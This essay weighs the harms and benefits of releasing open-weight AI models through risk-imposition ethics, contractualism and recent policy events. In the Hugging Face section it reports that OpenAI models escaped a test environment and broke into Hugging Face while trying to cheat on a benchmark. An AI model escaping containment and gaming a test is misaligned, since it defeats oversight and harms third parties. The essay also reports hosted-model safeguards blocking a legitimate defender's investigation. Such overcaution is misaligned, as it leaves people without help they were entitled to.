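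The Internet Watch Foundation says offenders who make AI-generated child sexual abuse images prefer open models. These models run on the offender's own computer without moderation. The foundation's analysts have seen some forums ban members who use hosted models, for fear that the companies could trace them. These bans are good evidence that hosted models deter some offenders. They don't show what share of the images come from open models, because analysts often cannot tell which model made a picture.

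Synthetic abuse images have victims when they show identifiable children or come from models trained on survivors' images. Some people argue that wholly synthetic images have no victim and might even keep offenders away from real children. The foundation cites a Finnish organisation's survey of people who view abuse material, in which 37 per cent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing it. The survey cannot establish that the viewing caused the contact, but it doesn't support the idea that synthetic images are a safe substitute.

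### Fraud and attacks on small organisations

Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues say such cases are well documented but systematic data on how common and serious they are remains limited. A developer therefore has good reason to expect some fraud but can't reliably estimate how much its own release would add.

The direct victims are the people criminals deceive, and the same loss hurts some of them much more than others. Losing $2,000 might annoy a wealthy person but leave a poorer one unable to pay several months' rent. Bad grammar has also been a warning sign, especially in languages that few foreign criminals speak. A model that writes fluent Icelandic or Swahili could remove that protection from people scammers used to find hard to reach.

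For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on analyses by AI companies, which have found criminals and state-linked groups using the companies' tools. These analyses tend to miss attacks that use privately run open-weight models, so finding few such attacks is little reassurance. Evidence from attacks that followed the release of a particular model, such as GLM-5.3, can fill part of this gap.

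Small organisations have a special reason to worry, because cheap attacks make it profitable to target victims with little money. Suppose a clinic would pay a ransom of $20,000 and an attack has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. The attacker can expect to make $400 on average, which is less than the $5,000 that a skilled intruder's time would cost. If a model does the same work for $50, attacking the clinic becomes profitable, as does attacking thousands of similar clinics. These figures are invented, but $50 is within the range of AISI's cost estimates for a long run on a simulated network. Those tests had no active defenders, so they may be a fair guide to attacks on a small clinic, though they are a poor guide to attacks on a bank.

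An attack on a clinic would also harm its patients. In May 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that did not use AI, forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments and divert ambulances. Faced with the same attack, a large hospital group may be able to move patients elsewhere, but the only clinic in a rural district probably can't.

Defenders can use a released model too, but it takes them time. Commey therefore gives each group its own delay between the publication of the weights and effective use. If attackers need a week and a hospital's software supplier needs six months to find, repair and distribute a fix, the hospital is at extra risk for most of those six months. The risk lasts longer if the hospital has nobody to install the fix.

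This disadvantage is probably greatest in poorer countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Adoption is only a rough guide to cyber defence, since a country with few chatbot users could still have an excellent security agency. But where few people use AI, few will be using it to repair hospital software, and attackers can reach those hospitals from anywhere.

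### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological misuse consists mainly of tests and forecasts. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty was a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than an observed case would be.

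The possible victims depend on the weapon. A toxin mostly harms people near the place where someone releases it, whereas a contagious disease can reach people who have never used a computer. The risk from a disease also varies between people. Older people died of covid-19 at far higher rates than younger ones, and poorer countries generally waited longer for vaccines. A different disease could have different victims, as in 1918, when influenza killed unusually many young adults. Countries with few hospital beds and no vaccine factories would be vulnerable in either case.

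Even a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe can matter. If a release added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, it would add an expected 100 deaths a year. In nearly every year nobody would die from this added risk, but in a rare year 10 million people would. The 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, and a developer that used such a number for a real model would have to explain where it came from.

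### How a developer can gain while others lose

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Commey includes this in a formula for what a purely self-interested developer gains from a release:

developer's gain = π − χ*J*

Here π is the developer's profit from the release, *J* is the total harm, and χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. Suppose the developer earns 10, the harm is 100 and its share is 5 per cent. It loses 5, leaving a net gain of 5, while other people lose 95. If the release brings no other benefits, the world is 90 worse off. With the same profit and share, the developer would gain from any release that did less than 200 in harm.

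Even if no one in this example is malicious and the developer estimates the harm perfectly, the developer can still profit from causing it. The sums paid on Civitai are small. Ghosh and colleagues found that requests for adult material of all kinds paid an average of $6, and Hawkins and colleagues put the total tips for "Celebrity" models at about $1,500. A woman who finds sexual images of herself online may spend years dealing with the result of a transaction worth a few dollars.

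Releasing a model can also benefit outsiders. Suppose that publishing the weights costs a developer 5 in lost sales, benefits other people by 130 and causes the same harm of 100, of which the developer again bears 5 per cent. The developer ends up 10 worse off and everyone else 35 better off. A selfish company would withhold this model even though releasing it would do more good than harm. The externality is therefore a reason not to base the decision on the developer's profit, whether the company makes its money from open models or closed ones. Courts could increase the developer's share of the harm by making it pay compensation, but we would still have to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

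### What an average leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people each have a wellbeing of 100. A release raises 990 of them to 101, because they get slightly better software, and lowers the other ten to 16, because somebody uses the model to wreck their lives. The gains total 990 and the losses 840, so average wellbeing rises by 0.15. That average doesn't show that ten people were badly harmed.

A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing and counts each unit equally, would approve of the release. Each of the ten people's losses counts 84 times as much as one of the small gains, but there are 99 times as many gains. A utilitarian would also count the fear that the episode causes among other people, which might change this verdict.

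Prioritarians think that a gain or loss matters more when the person it affects is badly off. One way to represent this is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing. Moving from 100 to 101 raises the square root by about 0.05, so the 990 gains come to 49. Falling from 100 to 16 lowers it from 10 to 4, so the ten losses come to 60, and the release is now a mistake. The square root is only one possible weighting, and with a milder one the gains would still outweigh the losses. Prioritarians have to explain how much extra weight the badly off should get, and they can't settle that by measurement.

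On a rights-based view, adding up the gains may be the wrong method. A child has a claim not to appear in fake sexual images, and that claim is no weaker if a million other people get a better drawing tool. This matches how most people think about such cases. But a right against every risk, however small, would also rule out cars and cameras. In addition, the developer only supplies the tool that an offender uses. A workable version of the view has to specify how likely and how serious a harm must be before creating the risk wrongs someone, and whether that person's consent would make a difference.

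Averages can also hide differences in risk before anyone suffers harm. Suppose people use a model to make sexual images of 100 residents of a town of 5,000 women and 5,000 men. The average risk is 1 per cent. If the victims split by sex as the models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues did, 96 are women, so a woman's risk is 1.92 per cent and a man's is 0.08 per cent. A man who judged the danger by his own risk would underestimate a woman's by a factor of 24.

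Developers can avoid some of this by reporting the expected losses for each group and the worst loss any one person is likely to suffer. They would still have to choose between the three views in hard cases. But all three favour preventing the worst losses when a developer can do so easily, for instance by removing sexual images from an image model's training data.

### People who are not yet born

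Copies of a model's weights last, so a release can harm people who were not yet born when the developer decided to publish them. For example, someone could use a model published in 2024 to make a harmful image of a child born in 2030. People who are not yet born cannot object to a release or buy protection from it, and today's customers and regulators have little reason to speak for them.

How much a release adds to people's risk depends on who would harm them. At Commey's illustrative rate for skilled attackers, after five years a release adds less than 1 per cent of the model's capability to what they could do anyway, but for casual offenders with no substitute, the added capability could last for decades. A disaster in the first few years could also have lasting effects, for example if an engineered disease never died out. Early benefits could last too, since curing a disease sooner helps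 everyone who would otherwise have caught it.

Commey's calculation discounts later harm, as economists usually do. At 3 per cent a year, a harm of 100 a century from now counts as only about 5. Some reasons for discounting are sound, such as the chance that the harm never happens or that richer descendants can repair it more easily, but neither implies that pain matters less because it comes later. A developer that has already allowed for these possibilities in its forecast should not discount the same harm again.

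Rights-based views have a further difficulty with people who do not yet exist. A release that changes the world enough will change who meets whom and which children they have. Someone born into a damaged world might never have existed without the release, so it is hard to say the release made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Utilitarians and prioritarians can largely avoid it when the number of future people stays the same, because they compare how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. A defender of rights could instead hold that everyone is owed certain basic conditions, such as a world without a permanent man-made plague, and that a developer who helps deny people those conditions can wrong them even if they are glad to be alive.

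## Find out who would gain, and what restriction would cost

A developer should measure the benefits of a release as strictly as the harms, counting only what people could not already get from an older open-weight model, a website or an API. Supporters of open release often skip this comparison and credit each new model with benefits that earlier open models already provide.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter to Washington dated 24 July, makes many of the usual claims for open weights. Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) reports that about 25 companies signed it at first, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition, give customers more control and help people defend themselves against attacks. They also admit that open weights carry "real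 and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace. They rely on an analogy with open-source software and give no measurements, so each claim needs to be tested separately.

### Cheaper and more private use

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. AISI's hacking tests, for example, cost less with GLM-5.2 than with the closed Opus 4.6. Open-weight models can also hold down the price of closed ones, because customers can switch. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, argues that without this pressure a few companies could charge far more, and says he would pay ten times today's prices himself.

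Only part of what users lose when a price rises is a loss to society. Suppose serving a clinic costs $2,000 a year, and competing hosts charge that much for an open-weight model. A company with no open competitor charges $6,000. A hundred clinics for which the model is worth $10,000 keep paying, so they lose $400,000 in total and the company gains the same amount. Another 50 clinics, for which it is worth $5,000, stop using it and lose $150,000 of benefit, which nobody else gains. Someone who only adds up money would count just the $150,000. A utilitarian or a prioritarian would also object to the transfer if it took money from poor patients and gave it to rich shareholders, who need it less.

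Open models offer privacy that hosted access can't fully match. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company. Companies that host models often keep customers' data because they need it to catch misuse. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But running a model privately also hides criminals' requests from the developer.

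Only people who run the model themselves get this benefit. A clinic that sends its records to a commercial host of Kimi K3 only changes which company sees them. For many confidential tasks, such as summarising medical notes, a smaller model that fits on the clinic's own computer may be good enough, in which case publishing a near-general model would add little privacy.

### Neglected languages and poorer countries

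Language models are usually worst at languages with little written material online. A company that sells hosted access has little commercial reason to improve its model for a language whose speakers bring in little revenue. If the weights are released, speakers can fine-tune the model on texts they have collected themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) gives several examples of such work. The research groups EleutherAI and BigScience had projects for people who speak less dominant languages, and the company Cohere was collecting fine-tuning data in hundreds of languages. These examples don't show how well the resulting models served the speakers.

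Free weights are less useful to people who lack the means to use them. Bengio and colleagues found that few people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Capable open-weight models have been free to download for years, so the price of the model is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Seger and colleagues mention training, fast internet connections and cloud computing as other requirements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that many groups lack the data to fine-tune a model or the computing power to experiment with it.

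Some governments are offering part of this help. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. That is a small number for several billion people, and China has diplomatic reasons for the offer. A developer that justifies a release by its benefits to poor countries should be able to name groups there that would run or adapt the model, and explain how those groups would pay for the hardware.

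### Independent research

Outsiders can find many faults without the weights. In one early trial, OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but Seger and colleagues note that few revealed anything OpenAI's own testers had missed. The weights matter more to researchers who want to study the calculations inside a model or find out how it behaves after fine-tuning.

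Researchers who use a hosted model also depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Seger and colleagues cite a team that wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions. The team left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because it could not find out whether this training was the only difference between the two. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing the Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research".

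A company could give selected researchers deeper access while keeping the weights private. Seger and colleagues warn that the company might favour friendly researchers, or influence results through the permissions it grants. But researchers do not need every new model. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, did their filtering experiments on small models of their own. Some behaviour appears only in more capable models, so releasing a near-general model would still help research, especially if it differed substantially from the models already public.

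### Freedom from a supplier's decisions

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

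Many customers had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives wrote to the government saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

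In late June the government let more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to let the government test future models before release.

The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the block as a warning against relying on one supplier. Customers still can't tell when another might happen. In early August, the US administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration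 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

If Fable's weights had been public, the order could not have switched off the copies that other people held. The US government could still have told American hosting companies to stop offering the model, but a Canadian bank with its own machines could have kept using it. A justified order would have had the same limits, so nobody could have withdrawn Fable if it had turned out to be seriously dangerous. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process, but complained that this order did not follow one.

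A back-up also doesn't have to be the best model available. GLM-5.2, which trailed the closed frontier by some months in AISI's tests, came out that same month. A company that lost Fable could have switched to GLM-5.2 and kept much of the benefit. A new open-weight model therefore adds to this insurance only to the extent that it is better than the best existing back-up.

But an open model kept as a back-up becomes less useful as it ages, so someone has to keep publishing new ones. In April 2026 Meta, long the best-known publisher of open weights, launched its first closed model, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Users of Meta's older models could keep them but had no right to a successor.

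### The argument from concentrated power

Unlike the June order, which lasted less than three weeks, dependence on a few suppliers could last for decades. Suppose near-general models come to do much of the work in hospitals, banks and government ministries, and three companies own all the good ones. Those companies could raise their prices, cut off a critic or decide which subjects a country's students may ask about. A government with authority over the companies could use them to do the same. Seger and colleagues point out that the major developers are unelected and mainly serve their own and their shareholders' interests. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", while accepting that many of the developers' leaders are thoughtful people.

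This dependence may be objectionable even if the companies behave well. Some political philosophers, called republicans (unrelated to the American party), hold that people are not free while somebody else could interfere with them at will, so even a slave with a kind master is unfree. On this view, a country whose hospitals can work only with a foreign company's permission has lost some of its freedom, even if the company never refuses. Open weights remove the need for permission, but only for models already published.

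The most extreme worry is that a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Coups have usually needed many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some have failed because these people refused. If AI systems could do enough of their work, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. The danger would be greatest if that group alone controlled the strongest models, because nobody else would have equally capable AI to help discover or resist the plot. Publishing the weights of such models would make exclusive control harder.

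Open release is a weaker protection against a coup than this argument suggests. The plotters' advantage would come from the newest private models, and publishing an older or weaker one would not remove it. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in general ability, which might be long enough to carry out a coup. Plotters could also remove the refusals from an open-weight model and use it unobserved, whereas the developer of a hosted model might notice them. Even if a parliament had the same model, it would still lack an army. Published weights protect better against ordinary commercial dependence, because customers mainly need to be able to switch suppliers.

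### What stays concentrated after the weights are public

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that claims about "open" AI often ignore how few companies dominate the industry. They also think people wrongly carry over expectations from open-source software. A programmer can change ordinary software and run the result on a laptop, but building a near-general model takes data centres, huge amounts of data and a large specialist staff. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, each controlled by different people and companies, and publishing the weights opens only one of these components.

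Even running the largest models is expensive. If the smallest machine that can run Kimi K3 rented for an illustrative $40 an hour, a year's use would cost about $350,000, not counting staff. A bank could afford this, but a village school would have to use a hosting company. The school could choose between hosts, but many of them buy their chips from Nvidia, and a government could pressure the hosts as one did Anthropic.

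Seger and colleagues divide the "democratisation" of AI into four parts: who can develop it, who can use it, who profits and who governs it. Open release helps most with development, because outsiders can study and modify the model. It also helps more people use AI and share in the profits, but it gives the general public hardly any say over how companies develop AI. It can even increase the original developer's influence, because outsiders improve the model for free, and the developer can build their improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

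People can also benefit from a model they never use. Seger and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that someone could misuse to design toxins. Even if only a small group of approved chemists could run it, everyone who needed the resulting medicines could still receive them. Anyone who wants to spread the benefits of a model should ask whether people need the model itself or what others can make with it.

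These objections refute the claim that publishing weights is enough to spread power, but not the more modest claim that a customer with ten possible hosts depends less on each of them than a customer with one supplier depends on that supplier.

### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

The signatories of the July letter argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied for the company on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he said that wide access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

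Commey's calculation dealt with how soon each side gets a model, while Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask what each side can do with research once it is published. They wrote after OpenAI delayed publishing the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security. How much attackers gain depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Those who gain most can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. How much defenders gain also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread.

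These factors usually favour publishing the details of a software flaw once the maker has had time to prepare a repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to most users. Flaws in physical locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security. They were not arguing against publication, since their comparison left out wider benefits such as economic growth.

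Releasing a near-general model is more complicated than publishing a single flaw, because the model can find many flaws and also help to repair them. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws, of which attackers know 20. After a release, both attackers and the supplier can find all 100, and the supplier patches 90 of them before anyone attacks. A hospital that installs every patch now has 10 flaws that attackers can use, down from 20, while one that installs half the patches has 55. Many organisations resemble the second hospital. Seger and colleagues note that users of open-source software more often than not fail to install updates. The same release could therefore make well-run organisations safer and badly run ones much less safe.

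In his main example, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready within a year, but vaccinating most of the world took far longer. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that a solution may be slow and costly to spread even if it exists. Amodei's example is a forecast about what models might do, and he says rigorous testing before release should settle such questions.

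Testing a model can answer only part of the question. Researchers can measure how much the model helps someone plan an attack, but they would have to study the defenders separately to learn how fast factories can make a vaccine or how many hospitals install their updates.

Biology and hacking also differ in how many defenders need the model. A few hundred laboratories and companies do most vaccine development, so a developer could approve them one by one. Almost every organisation has software to protect, and no developer could check them all. Wide access is therefore much easier to justify on defensive grounds in computer security than in biology. Since the same model file contains both abilities, a developer that accepts this reasoning has a good reason to filter dangerous biology out of the training data before releasing a model to help cyber defenders. Moonshot, by contrast, filtered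 Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit its hacking ability, which probably also made the model a little less useful to defenders.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems and wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried hosted models, but according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The attacker's data and the login details it contained never left the company.

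The case shows that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that a model some months behind the frontier can still be good enough for the work. One case can't show how often this happens or whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also had AI specialists and suitable hardware, which a small hospital would probably lack. If Anthropic had approved the investigators in advance, they might have been able to use its models, though the confidential data would still have left Hugging Face's systems.

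GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case supports keeping a capable open-weight model available more than it supports publishing a stronger one. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The attack came from closed models, not from a criminal with an open-weight model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. This supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe, but it does not show that open ones are safer.

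### Who profits from each position

Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open models protect Nvidia's chip sales because they spread the work of AI among many companies, none of them big enough to design its own chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon and DigitalOcean, which both signed the July letter, rent out the machines. When a developer gives away a model, these companies can charge customers to run it without having paid to train it. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised open models for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

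Free open-weight rivals could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits just as both companies prepare to go public. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules against open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave the lead in open models to other countries. Anthropic wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, including its own, but open-weight developers would probably find the tests harder to pass because they can't rely on safeguards that users can remove.

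A company's business does not always predict which letters it will sign. Google and OpenAI both joined the July letter although they sell mostly closed models, and OpenAI has also warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Signing a letter is easy, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company believes. Admissions that go against a company's interests deserve more weight. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", although they compete with what Anthropic sells.

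## Decide whether affected people must agree, and how they could

When a developer publishes a near-general model, it exposes about 8 billion people to whatever others do with it, without asking them first or letting them opt out later. Unlike a patient offered an experimental drug, a farmer in Peru cannot refuse the added risk that somebody will use the model to attack her nearest hospital, and she will probably never hear that the model exists. The developer has to decide whether it needs her agreement and, if so, what could count as agreement from someone it will never meet.

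Releasing a model's weights is what philosophers call risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Philosophers have mostly written about cars, factories and vaccines, but many of their arguments apply to model weights too, because all of these endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

### The right not to be put at risk

Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) begins with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The gun does not go off and the neighbour never finds out. The man has clearly wronged him without injuring him, and a passer-by could justifiably have used force to stop it. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed. If they do, a developer cannot defend a reckless release by pointing out that nothing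 has gone wrong.

But a right against every risk would forbid most of ordinary life, including cooking, driving and heating a house, and would stop developers from releasing even a spelling checker. Making toast, for example, creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills the people next door. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in 1974, when he asked how small the chance of a rights-violating harm can be and still count as a violation itself.

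One repair, which Judith Jarvis Thomson examined in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), is that people have a right only against high risks. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Smith points out that this would permit the man to play Russian roulette on the sleeper if he picked at random from 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which held a bullet. The sleeper's risk would be 1 in 600,000, but the act would still be outrageous.

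A threshold also gives strange results when many people share a risk. In an example by David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where his one neighbour would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning, or in a river, where a million people downstream would each face a chance of 1 in a million. With a threshold between those numbers, using the pond would violate the neighbour's rights, but using the river would violate nobody's. Yet the river is far more dangerous, since the chance that at least one person is poisoned is nearly two in three. An open release also spreads risk across many people, so a developer that reports only the risk to an average person leaves out the much larger chance that someone will be harmed.

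McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, but that good enough reasons can outweigh it. On this view, making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, but permissibly. Smith thinks this makes rights too weak, because a right that can be outweighed by somebody's wish for toast protects very little. He suggests that the right depends on how abnormal the harm would be, rather than how improbable. If a neighbour died after someone made toast, people would ask what had gone wrong with the wiring or the smoke alarm. But nobody would need a further explanation if the sleeper died in the roulette case, however many revolvers there were.

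Smith's test suits some harms from open weights better than others. So many people have copies of GLM-5.3 that one of them using it for fraud would need no special explanation. A pandemic probably would need one, because it would take a skilled attacker, a laboratory and a series of failures by the people who should have stopped the attacker. Under the test, a release could then be wrong because of the risk of fraud but permissible despite the risk of a pandemic. That seems backwards, since the pandemic could kill millions, so a developer cannot consider only a right of this kind.

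### A fair share of the system's benefits

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, asks what it takes to override a right that other considerations can override. He reaches his answer by correcting simpler rules. One rule accepts a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them, which would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country earned enough from it. Requiring the benefits to go to the person at risk would ban car traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from strangers' driving.

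People can solve this problem by exchanging permissions, so that you may drive near me if I may drive near you. They can also exchange different risks. A woman may breathe fumes from a nearby factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere breathe fumes from a factory that makes the products she does buy. But a system of such exchanges could benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society whose upper class lives in safety while its workers do all the dangerous jobs and end up barely better off than they would be outside society. He therefore concludes that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

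Under this condition, the developer needs a reason for exposing the Peruvian farmer in particular to risk, even if the world's total gains exceed its total losses. It may have one if the model helps her doctor or the people who develop her seeds. But few people in much of Latin America use AI, so the benefits may reach her late or not at all. The condition is even harder to meet for a schoolgirl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her, because cheaper software is not fair compensation for that harm.

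A developer could abuse the condition by claiming that AI is good for everyone, so any single release counts as part of a fair system. The rules for cars show what would make such a claim credible. Drivers need licences and insurance, and a government that answers to pedestrians can lower the speed limit when too many of them die. Few arrangements like these exist for open weights within countries, and almost none exist between them. Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal that needs more detail, so it cannot settle whether a particular release is fair. But it suggests ways to make one fairer, such as removing the abilities that cause the worst losses, paying to protect vulnerable hospitals or setting aside money to compensate victims.

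### What people would accept if someone asked them

Requiring everyone's actual consent would not work even in one town. Hansson notes that you could veto my driving and I could veto your coal fire, until nobody could do anything. Philosophers have therefore turned to hypothetical consent, asking what people would agree to under fair conditions. In the best-known version, by John Rawls, people choose rules for their society without knowing what position they will have in it.

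Hansson objects that people in this situation might still disagree, because they may have different attitudes to risk. Rawls expected them to protect whoever ends up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise average wellbeing. In the earlier example of a release that slightly helps 990 people and wrecks the lives of ten, Harsanyi's choosers would accept the release and Rawls's would reject it. Since nobody has actually agreed to anything, hypothetical consent can at most show that the developer's reasons are good.

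In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an act is right depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's, so contractualists would save Ann.

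It is less clear what contractualists should say when nobody knows who will be harmed. Rüger discusses a case by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 0.1 per cent chance of dying but otherwise leaves them unharmed, so about 1,000 will die. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom the doctors can already name.

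Contractualists who judge by the outcome choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 2, because some child will almost certainly die after Vaccine 2 and will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick judges by each child's prospects beforehand. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, Vaccine 1 gives each child 8 and Vaccine 2 gives each an expected 9.99. Doctors who choose Vaccine 2 can therefore tell every parent that it was the best choice for their child. They could not say this about Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 families whose children it would not protect, so Frick rejects it. Scanlon first judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

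Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. In one of his cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose stronger glass stops the bullets but splinters and disfigures the people inside, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism implies that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, so each has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, shooting at the weak box is then the better choice, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference.

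A developer also does not know exactly whom its release will harm, but it can often find out which kinds of people are most at risk. The victims of image models, for example, are mostly women and girls. Frick allows doctors to use a vaccine without knowing whom it will fail, but only because there are limits to what they can reasonably spend on finding out. By the same reasoning, a developer that could cheaply find out who is most at risk cannot justify the release to those people by citing the average person's prospects.

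In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Suikkanen describes a problem with each way of judging. If contractualists judge by outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policies, but if they judge only by expectations, their theory may be no different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This seems right for a release, because the developer may have to justify it to a victim afterwards as well as to the public beforehand. But the proposal leaves open how to weigh the harms against the risks.

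### Eight hundred expected deaths

As an invented example, suppose a release gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-ten-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 800, but the same total can arise in very different ways.

The risks could be independent, like those of separate road accidents. The number of deaths would then be close to 800, with about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 745 and 855. Or there could be a 1 per cent chance of a single disaster that kills 80,000 people, with everyone in the world equally likely to be a victim. Each person's risk would still be 1 in 10 million, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies. Or all the danger could fall on one region of 8 million people, each of whom would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, while everyone else faced none.

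| How to judge the risk | Independent risks worldwide | A 1 per cent chance of 80,000 deaths | All in one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| A right against risks above 1 in a million | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Contractualism before the outcome | Very weak complaints | Equally weak complaints | Complaints 1,000 times stronger |
| Contractualism after the outcome | Somebody almost certainly has a complaint against dying | A 99 per cent chance that nobody does | Somebody almost certainly has a complaint against dying |
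| Hansson's fair system | Depends on whether each person benefits fairly | Depends on whether each person benefits fairly | Fails unless the region gets a fair share of the benefits |

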